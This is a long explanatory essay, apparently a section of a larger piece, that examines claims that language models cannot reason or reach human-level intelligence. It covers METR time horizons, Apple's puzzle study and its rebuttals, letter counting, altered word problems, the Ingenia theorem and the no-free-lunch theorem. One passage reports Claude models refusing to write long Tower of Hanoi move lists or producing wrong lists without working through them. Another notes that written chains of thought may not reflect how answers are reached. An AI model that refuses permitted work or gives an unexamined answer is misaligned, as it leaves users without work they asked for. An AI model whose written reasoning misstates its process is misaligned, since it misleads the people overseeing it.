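Errors are easy to count in puzzles and sums, but a job such as writing software has steps of very different difficulty and many chances to test the work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures success on such tasks. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

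Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

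These numbers are imprecise at the long end. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others.

Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. If the error rate per minute were constant, a system that succeeds on 90 per cent of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21 per cent of 30-minute ones (0.9¹⁵). Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task time, so Fithian warns that going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger advance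 than going from 3 minutes to 30.

Data from real work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents at the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, and the October figure for the longer tasks would be about 21 per cent instead of 35.

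On short tasks, however, the agents did worse than a constant error rate would imply. At a constant rate, 46 per cent success on three-hour tasks would mean 80 per cent success on tasks of about 50 minutes. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour, and Google's on tasks of about nine. Naam objects that, at this level of reliability, forecasts based on METR's chart overstate what AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 30. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to predict performance on ordinary work. It doesn't help LeCun's argument, though, because the agents' success was low on short tasks and declined slowly on longer ones, which suggests that much depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at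 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes whole, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 per cent. If independent, permanent errors were the only reason for failure, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent would have required the error rate to fall by a factor of about four, since ln 0.025 / ln 0.413 ≈ 4.2.

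### Where the formula holds

LeCun's formula correctly gives the chance of completing n steps without error when every step has the same independent chance of error. It also explains why long tasks require a very low rate of uncorrected errors. However, it does not give the chance of a correct final result when the system can find and fix its mistakes, or show that the error rate cannot fall. Writing one token at a time therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of task a system can complete.

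The argument is strongest for work in which nobody can check a step until much later. Majumdar points out that a program can test code as the model writes it, but the quality of a line in a poem depends on lines that don't exist yet. In one of METR's newer tasks that require judgement, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is unclear from this result whether errors accumulated or the models lacked good ideas from the start.

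## The Apple puzzle study and the claim that models cannot reason

Failures on long tasks have also led people to the broader conclusion that language models do not reason at all. The best-known evidence comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, increasingly large versions of classic puzzles. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The researchers wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

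### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles partly because published mathematics tests may be in a model's training data. They noticed that people had scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while models had scored lower. Puzzles also let an experimenter raise the difficulty without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task at size N | Fewest moves |
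|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue pieces along a row with one empty cell | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with N |
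| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Grows roughly in line with N |

The prompt included the rules. A simulator checked the moves, and an answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The study mainly compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model gave 25 answers for each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

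On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but close to the point of collapse the chains unexpectedly became shorter, even though most were well below the token limit. When the prompt included a solution algorithm, accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised the researchers, because carrying out a method should be easier than finding one.

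### From the puzzles to "cannot reason"

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but the public discussion was less careful. *When a chatbot becomes a chatgod* (2025), a post on the blog World of Weird Things, took the study to mean that language models "can't actually reason and problem solve". *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the study, and that critics used it to call the models mere stochastic parrots. The Guardian's piece was a column by Gary Marcus about AIs that "break down over puzzles a child can do". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus wrote that the study cast serious doubt on whether language models could ever reach general AI on their own. In *Seven replies to the viral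 Apple reasoning paper* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison attributed much of the reaction to the study's title, which he wrote had caught the attention of people who already considered language models over-hyped.

We can conclude from a collapse in accuracy that models "cannot reason" only if we assume that they failed because they couldn't reason, rather than because of something else in the task. We also have to assume that a system either reasons or doesn't, so failing one test of reasoning rules out the ability in general.

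### How long the answers are

Each extra disc in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves required and adds one. The table below uses an estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect answer for someone who knows the method and gets each move right 99 per cent of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
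| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

No model could have written out the answer for 13 or more discs within 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version of their paper. They correctly pointed out that the token limit does not explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight discs, where the list of moves is short.

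Ordinary slips explain more of the collapse. Someone who errs once in a hundred moves would also seem to collapse between six and nine discs, with no change in their understanding of the puzzle. The models' first errors typically came at around move 40 with eight discs and around move 100 with ten, which is roughly what an error rate of 1 to 2.5 per cent per move would produce. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude got past move 100 with ten discs but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12, and in River Crossing with three pairs the first error came as early as move 4.

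Another explanation is that the models stopped attempting the full solution. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, METR researcher Lawrence Chan reports repeating the Tower of Hanoi test. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. The newer Claude Opus 4 often refused to write the list at all. That would explain why the chains of thought got shorter. Kevin Bryan, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, compares it to having five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper. Most people would give an approximate answer, and Bryan argues that reinforcement learning trains models to do the same.

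Giving up may be sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The explanation that the models gave up also fits less well at eight discs, where they tried and made mistakes.

### A puzzle with no solution

River Crossing had a plainer fault because some of its puzzles had no solution. With N pairs and a boat that holds k people, the puzzle can be solved only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, so the largest solvable puzzle had 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 pairs. They also tested larger puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure.

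In the revised paper, they kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied that their finding stood because the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. This is a good answer as far as those models are concerned. Removing the impossible puzzles took away no evidence, and the models' failure on solvable ones still needed explaining.

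### The rebuttal that was a joke

The first rebuttal to spread widely made both objections. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had Claude Opus write most of it. 9to5Mac (2025) presented it as a "detailed rebuttal". Lawsen then said in a post, quoted in Kellogg (2025), that he had meant it as obvious satire, and The Decoder reported that it was a joke full of errors.

One important error in the first version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the assumption that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. Under that assumption, M moves take about 5M² tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out at six or seven discs, almost exactly where accuracy collapsed. Lawsen later corrected the calculation, which moved the limit to 12 or 13 discs and left the collapse unexplained. The corrected version suggests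 instead that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left.

Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was right, whatever he intended by it. He also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, and nearly all their programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. Chan considers this evidence that the models understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for famous puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in an exam. It would be fairer to test models by asking for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle.

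The finding about supplied algorithms is also weaker than it looks. For Checker Jumping, the prompt described a search that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it still had to do the searching. Pushkin and Abbé later gave models a strategy that picks a good move directly, and classified the errors that remained. In Checker Jumping, most of the errors by OpenAI's o4-mini came from choosing the right move and then miscopying the board, for instance by leaving one piece out of a long row of identical ones. They suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent this. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disc has its own number, most errors were wrong moves.

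### What an independent replication found

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials of each version. They limited River Crossing to solvable cases, and most of the failures disappeared. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

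That last result is less impressive than it sounds. If the boat holds four, one pair can stay in it and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, which takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings and never breaks a rule. The difficult cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, which undermines the original graphs of accuracy against size.

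Shortening the answers did not fix the failures on Tower of Hanoi. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, and Gemini still failed consistently at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth without end. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), a model made one move at a time through a program that showed it the resulting position, and this did not delay the collapse either. (The run of more than a million moves in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also used votes on every move.) Some of the weakness that Apple reported was therefore real, at least in the models of 2025.

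### Newer models on the puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported similar collapses on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models tested included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50 per cent once a puzzle passed a certain size. The study accepted only complete answers in an exact format, so a misplaced bracket counted as a failure.

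Utsho and colleagues argue that a system which really reasons should get worse gradually, and that a sudden drop indicates pattern matching. But their own formula for the chance of success, which is the same as LeCun's, implies a sudden drop in Tower of Hanoi even when the accuracy per step never changes. This is because the number of steps roughly doubles with every disc, as the table above shows.

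Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that Apple's results came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. He gave no test results. GPT-5.5 is newer than any OpenAI model that Utsho and colleagues tested, so his claim may be compatible with their findings. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks newer models can handle harder problems before they fail, though the improvement is uneven, and that they have not learned the underlying algorithms.

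### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

People have made the same argument from smaller failures. In 2024, many shared screenshots of chatbots saying that "strawberry" has two r's instead of three, and asked how such a system could be intelligent.

The model makes this mistake largely because it receives numbered tokens instead of letters. A person can see the p's in "unhappiness" and count them, but the model gets "appiness" as the number 66291 in Keller and Eisenmann's example, and it can't tell from that number that the token has eight letters, two of which are p. It can answer only if it has learned from other text how the token is spelled. This may also be why GPT-3 could hardly ever reverse a word, even after 100 examples.

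A model can get around this by first writing the word with its letters separated, which gives each letter its own token. Reasoning models can do this in their chain of thought. Recent models vary widely in how well they handle unusual text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways, some of which distorted the text itself. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Models with public weights lost far more, and some, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, solved none of the problems under certain distortions. The paper attributes this partly to the models' dependence on familiar tokens.

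Miscounting letters can matter to someone checking a password or a genetic sequence, but it is poor evidence about a model's ability to reason. A person who had only ever heard a word might miscount its letters too.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

School mathematics offers a more direct test. Models might do well on GSM8K, a well-known collection of word problems, because the problems were in their training data. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues, some of whom later worked on the puzzle study, turned 100 of the problems into templates called GSM-Symbolic. As *GSM-SEM* (2026) explains, a program fills each template with new names and numbers, so researchers can test a model on many versions of one problem.

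They also added clauses that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. Suppose a baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and 36 in the afternoon, eight of them in an old oven. The baker has made 60 rolls, but a model that tends to use every number may subtract eight and answer 52. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent in the original study.

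This is better evidence of shallow processing than the puzzles are. The answer is short, no letters are hidden, and the problem has a solution. If a model can solve the problem only when the clause is removed, it has probably relied on how such problems usually look.

Later studies have found a smaller effect. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* altered the same 100 problems in seven ways and at increasing strength. Of the models it tested, only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant context. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested which features of the added clauses lower accuracy. Misleading clauses lowered it by about ten percentage points. Harmless filler that contained a number lowered it by five to seven points, and filler without a number made no measurable difference. The extra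 numbers caused errors even when the models wrote out their reasoning. The weakness has shrunk a good deal since 2024 but persists in some models.

### Altered stories about belief

Tomer Ullman made a small change of the same kind in his story about the transparent bag of popcorn, to challenge the claim that language models understand other people's beliefs. GPT-3.5 often got the story wrong. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others think, and Ullman concluded that whatever such models contain is "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

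To solve the altered story, the reader has to work out first that a person can see through the bag, and then that someone who sees popcorn will believe there is popcorn inside. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. In 2025, Pi and colleagues supplied the first step by spelling out what transparency implies. Many errors then disappeared, so those errors had not come from an inability to reason about belief.

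The analysis does not fully excuse the models' mistakes, because some errors remained, and a child would not need to be told that people can see through a transparent bag. Ullman's results with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### When a failure shows a missing ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student who knows French may still fail an oral exam because of a bad telephone line, and the examiner can check for this by repeating the exam on a better line. Pi and colleagues did much the same for the false-belief stories, and their method works in general. Researchers remove one suspected obstacle, make sure the task still requires the ability in question just as much, and see whether the failure persists.

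If the length of the answer may be the obstacle, testers can ask for a few steps at a time. If the format may be the problem, they can number the pieces or separate the letters, and if the model may be missing a fact, they can supply it. They should also check that the problem has a solution. If the model still fails after all of this, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. The failures on River Crossing mostly disappeared under such checks, at least with a newer model, while the failures on Tower of Hanoi persisted when the model was asked for only a few steps at a time.

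The method also constrains a model's defenders. They have to say beforehand which change of format would fix a failure. Otherwise they could blame every failure on the format, and no evidence could count against any model. The popular explanation of the Tower of Hanoi result was that the answers were too long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this and found that it explained at most part of the result.

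Even a clear failure shows only a limit of the particular model tested. Anyone who calls it a barrier for the whole technology has to explain why further training will not remove it. Chan asks critics for either a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and names some weaknesses that might qualify if they stopped improving: sensitivity to how a question is worded, unreliable citations, and poor performance over very long contexts.

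The distinction may not matter to a user, because a model that has learned the method but makes a mistake at move 40 still gives a wrong answer. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

### The same tests for people

Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake, and would write a program instead. If such a failure showed an inability to reason, as the headlines implied, Chan could not reason either. *We should not describe LRMs as thinking* (2025), a post on the mathematician's blog mathbabe, describes giving the puzzle to the author's 16-year-old son, who took about a minute to get his bearings, and argues that models never have such a moment of understanding. But understanding the puzzle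 is a different task from listing 255 moves without an error, which is what Apple asked the models to do.

The comparison doesn't completely excuse the models. A patient person with a pencil could probably finish eight discs by checking the position after every move, and the models had room to do the same in their chains of thought. Marcus sets a related standard in a passage that Willison quotes, where he says he is not interested in a general AI that "can't do arithmetic". People can't reliably multiply long numbers in their heads, but we expect machines to. Chan answers that a model with a code interpreter meets this standard, and that there is no reason to judge the model without the tools that come with the product.

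### The same tests for successes

A correct answer can mislead as much as a wrong one, because the question may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found a shortcut that works only on that kind of test. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using surface features instead of the rules the puzzles were meant to test. Mitchell says that to trust a system, users need it to get the right answer for the right reason.

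A convincing chain of thought doesn't prove that a model reasons, because the written steps may have little to do with its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a study of open models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had hardly any effect on the answer. Kambhampati's group replaced correct reasoning texts with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal task did not suffer. He thinks the models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, and that the written steps are a kind of mumbling that jogs the memory. But a network can compute something that its written steps don't describe, so an unfaithful chain of thought doesn't prove that no reasoning took place.

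Some successes are hard to explain by memory or a shortcut. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. There was no existing solution to copy. Kambhampati welcomed the result but still doubts that such models reason step by step in the way their text suggests.

Chan traces much of the dispute to the assumption that a system either reasons by truly general rules or has only memorised examples. Rules of thumb, which work in many cases and fail in others, fall between the two, and Chan points out that people rely on them constantly, for instance to catch a ball without solving any equations. A model that makes a hundred legal moves and then an illegal one fits neither extreme. It makes more sense to ask how far the model's methods carry over to new problems. They can carry over far in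 mathematical research but not very far in moving discs between pegs.

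## The claimed proof that machines cannot learn human-level intelligence

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Such a proof could rule out future models, whereas failed puzzles show only what particular models could not do when tested. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build such a system by machine learning.

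A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Dr Ingenia receives samples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it, such as a question and a reply. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of the situation. In each situation s, some set B_s out of all possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

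P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of choosing at random. If four out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time. The second term is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. With situations of 10,000 digits, a margin of 1/n² is one in 100 million.

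The other conditions also make the engineer's task easier. The data contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The method doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

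### The steps of the proof

The proof relies on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is either 0 or 1, along with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss.

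The problem is to decide which of the two cases holds. The cases are very different, but they are hard to tell apart because the data can look like noise to anyone who hasn't found the program. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many scheduling problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

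Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has an efficient learning method, M.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call each x a situation and each y a behaviour, set K equal to k, and run M on the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that the first case is true. Otherwise, answer that the second is.

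In the first case, M should find a program that beats chance, and in the second there is none to find. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. If that is impossible, M cannot exist. (Strictly, the proof also needs the assumption that no efficient method, even one that uses random numbers, solves NP-hard problems. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.)

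Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, and to any plan to build these separately and combine them. In a later article, van Rooij and Guest write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

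### One symbol for two kinds of data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the second step. The paper appeared in 2026 in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for the source of the data. When they describe Dr Ingenia's task, D produces human behaviour, but in the proof M receives data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not have anything to do with people. M may learn human behaviour and still fail on these other data, just as someone who can learn any human language may be unable to break a cipher.

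The appendix to the original paper avoids this gap by requiring M to work for any D that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof can then go through, but it is now about a method that can learn practically anything. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient method can do that. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, are easy to compute, but their designers try to make the outputs look random to anyone who sees only examples.

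Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout would prove that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Neural networks have learned to do this well since 2012. A defender could insist that they somehow managed an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds an easy task, which is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A short program can add up the pixel values and compare the total with a threshold, which a learner can find from a few examples. By the same proof, learning this would be intractable too.

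The theorem's low bar for success causes another problem. Nearly all strings of characters are nonsense as a reply to a question, so random choice would almost never produce a suitable one. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply one time in ten would do far better than chance. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer. But van Rooij and colleagues apply it to today's systems, and write that these fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately". They argue that the systems' likeness to people disappears under rigorous tests. Such tests can show that a model differs from people in important ways, but not that it does no better than chance.

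The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with how children learn. If cognition is computation, as the theorem assumes, a child's brain is a computational system that learns to behave like the people around it from a limited number of examples. Evolution gave that brain a lot of built-in structure, but the theorem also allows built-in structure in Dr Ingenia's method.

### Easy cases of hard problems

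A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out an efficient method that solves every instance of a problem, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding out whether a set of conditions can all be true together. SAT is the best-known NP-complete problem, meaning that it is NP-hard and its solutions are easy to check.

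Suppose a host is deciding whom to invite, under three conditions: Ann or Ben must come, Cara must come if Ann does, and Ann and Cara can't both come. If Ann comes, Cara must come too, which breaks the third condition. So Ann stays away and Ben comes. With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ guest lists, but the host doesn't have to try them all. As long as every condition involves only two people, each decision forces a chain of others, which ends either in a contradiction or in a set of choices the host can keep. The host has to follow at most 200 of these chains. This special case is called 2-SAT, and computers can easily solve even very large examples of it.

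The method fails on conditions with three people, such as "Ann, Ben or Cara must come", because if Ann stays at home, either of the others could come and the chain branches. No known method solves every such list efficiently, but the host can't infer from this how hard a particular list is without an examination of its structure. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about claims that some task of an ideal AI is NP-hard. A system may exploit a regularity in the instance it faces, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem.

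Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. This structure may or may not make human behaviour easy enough to learn, and Guerzhoy says explicitly that neither side has proved its case.

### Possible defences and the wider case

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the proof restricts the data, since a computer must be able to produce the samples efficiently, as a brain presumably does. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, because a program can efficiently produce strings that no person would ever say.

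A better defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour contains the hard cases. For example, someone could encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used only once. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text from the messages alone. Guerzhoy agrees, but objects that this learning problem is artificial because it is hard only if the data leave out the pad. If the data include people's intermediate steps, or computer code for the algorithms they follow, learning may become much easier. A defender would have to show that some important part of human behaviour is unlearnable even with natural data.

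Neither defence is a published reply from the theorem's authors. Van Rooij and Guest restate the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review article, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection.

Most of that article makes a wider case about cognitive science, and much of that case doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest oppose using AI systems as stand-ins for the participants in psychological experiments, or as theories of the mind. Sailors could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them by the pull of the moon, and a model that predicts what people do may likewise explain nothing about how they do it. A correlation between a model's activity and brain activity doesn't help much either, since the parts of a digital clock correlate with those of a mechanical one even though the two work differently.

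Van Rooij and colleagues want researchers to use computation to make theories precise and to check whether a mind could carry out what the theories describe. They reject what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Van Rooij told Radboud University that part of the problem is pressure on researchers to write as many papers as possible, while good science is slow. This is a reasonable warning to psychologists, but someone could accept it and still expect general AI, because an AI system could do most intellectual work without explaining anything about the human mind.

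### The no-free-lunch theorem

People also sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general learning is impossible. The theorem states that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other.

In a small example, each of the eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, has a label of 0 or 1. A learner has seen that 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0, while 100 and 101 have the label 1. In these five cases, the label equals the first digit. The unseen strings are 011, 110 and 111, which can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways. A learner that copies the first digit predicts 0, 1 and 1 for them. A second learner, which predicts the opposite of the first digit for any unseen string, predicts 1, 0 and 0.

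| True labels of 011, 110, 111 | Correct if the learner copies the first digit | Correct if the learner reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both learners average 1.5 out of three, the same as tossing a coin. Every other learner would too, because each unseen string has the label 0 in four of the rows and 1 in the other four.

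The average gives all eight rows equal weight, which assumes that the five known labels give no information about the other three. If that were true, people could not learn from experience either. But if simple rules are more common than exceptions, the row that continues the pattern (0, 1, 1) is more likely than the others. If it has a probability of one half and the other seven rows share the rest equally, the first learner gets 2.14 of the three labels right on average, and the second gets 0.86.

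An inductive bias is a preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. It helps when the preference matches patterns in the world. For example, convolutional networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so what they learn about an ear in one corner also applies in the others. The random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment created conditions close to those in the theorem, so their networks did no better than chance on new images.

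The theorem shows that no method can learn well in every conceivable world. General AI needs to learn only in ours, and people are evidence that this is possible. Researchers need experiments to find out whether neural networks have a suitable bias for every kind of intellectual work. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find a good enough bias, but notes that no mathematical result rules one out.

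### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some impossibility theorems do apply to particular networks. The earliest famous one concerns the perceptron, a network with a single layer, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in 1969. With two inputs, it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than some threshold t, and 0 otherwise. No amount of training can make it output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, t must be at least 0. To output 1 when only one input is 1, both w₁ and w₂ must be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A second layer removes the limit, since one unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output can subtract the second result from the first.

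Transformers, the design behind most language models, have a subtler limit. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of calculation for each new token, whether the text before it has ten tokens or 10,000. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the model does more work on a longer text but can't do more steps in sequence. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit can, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

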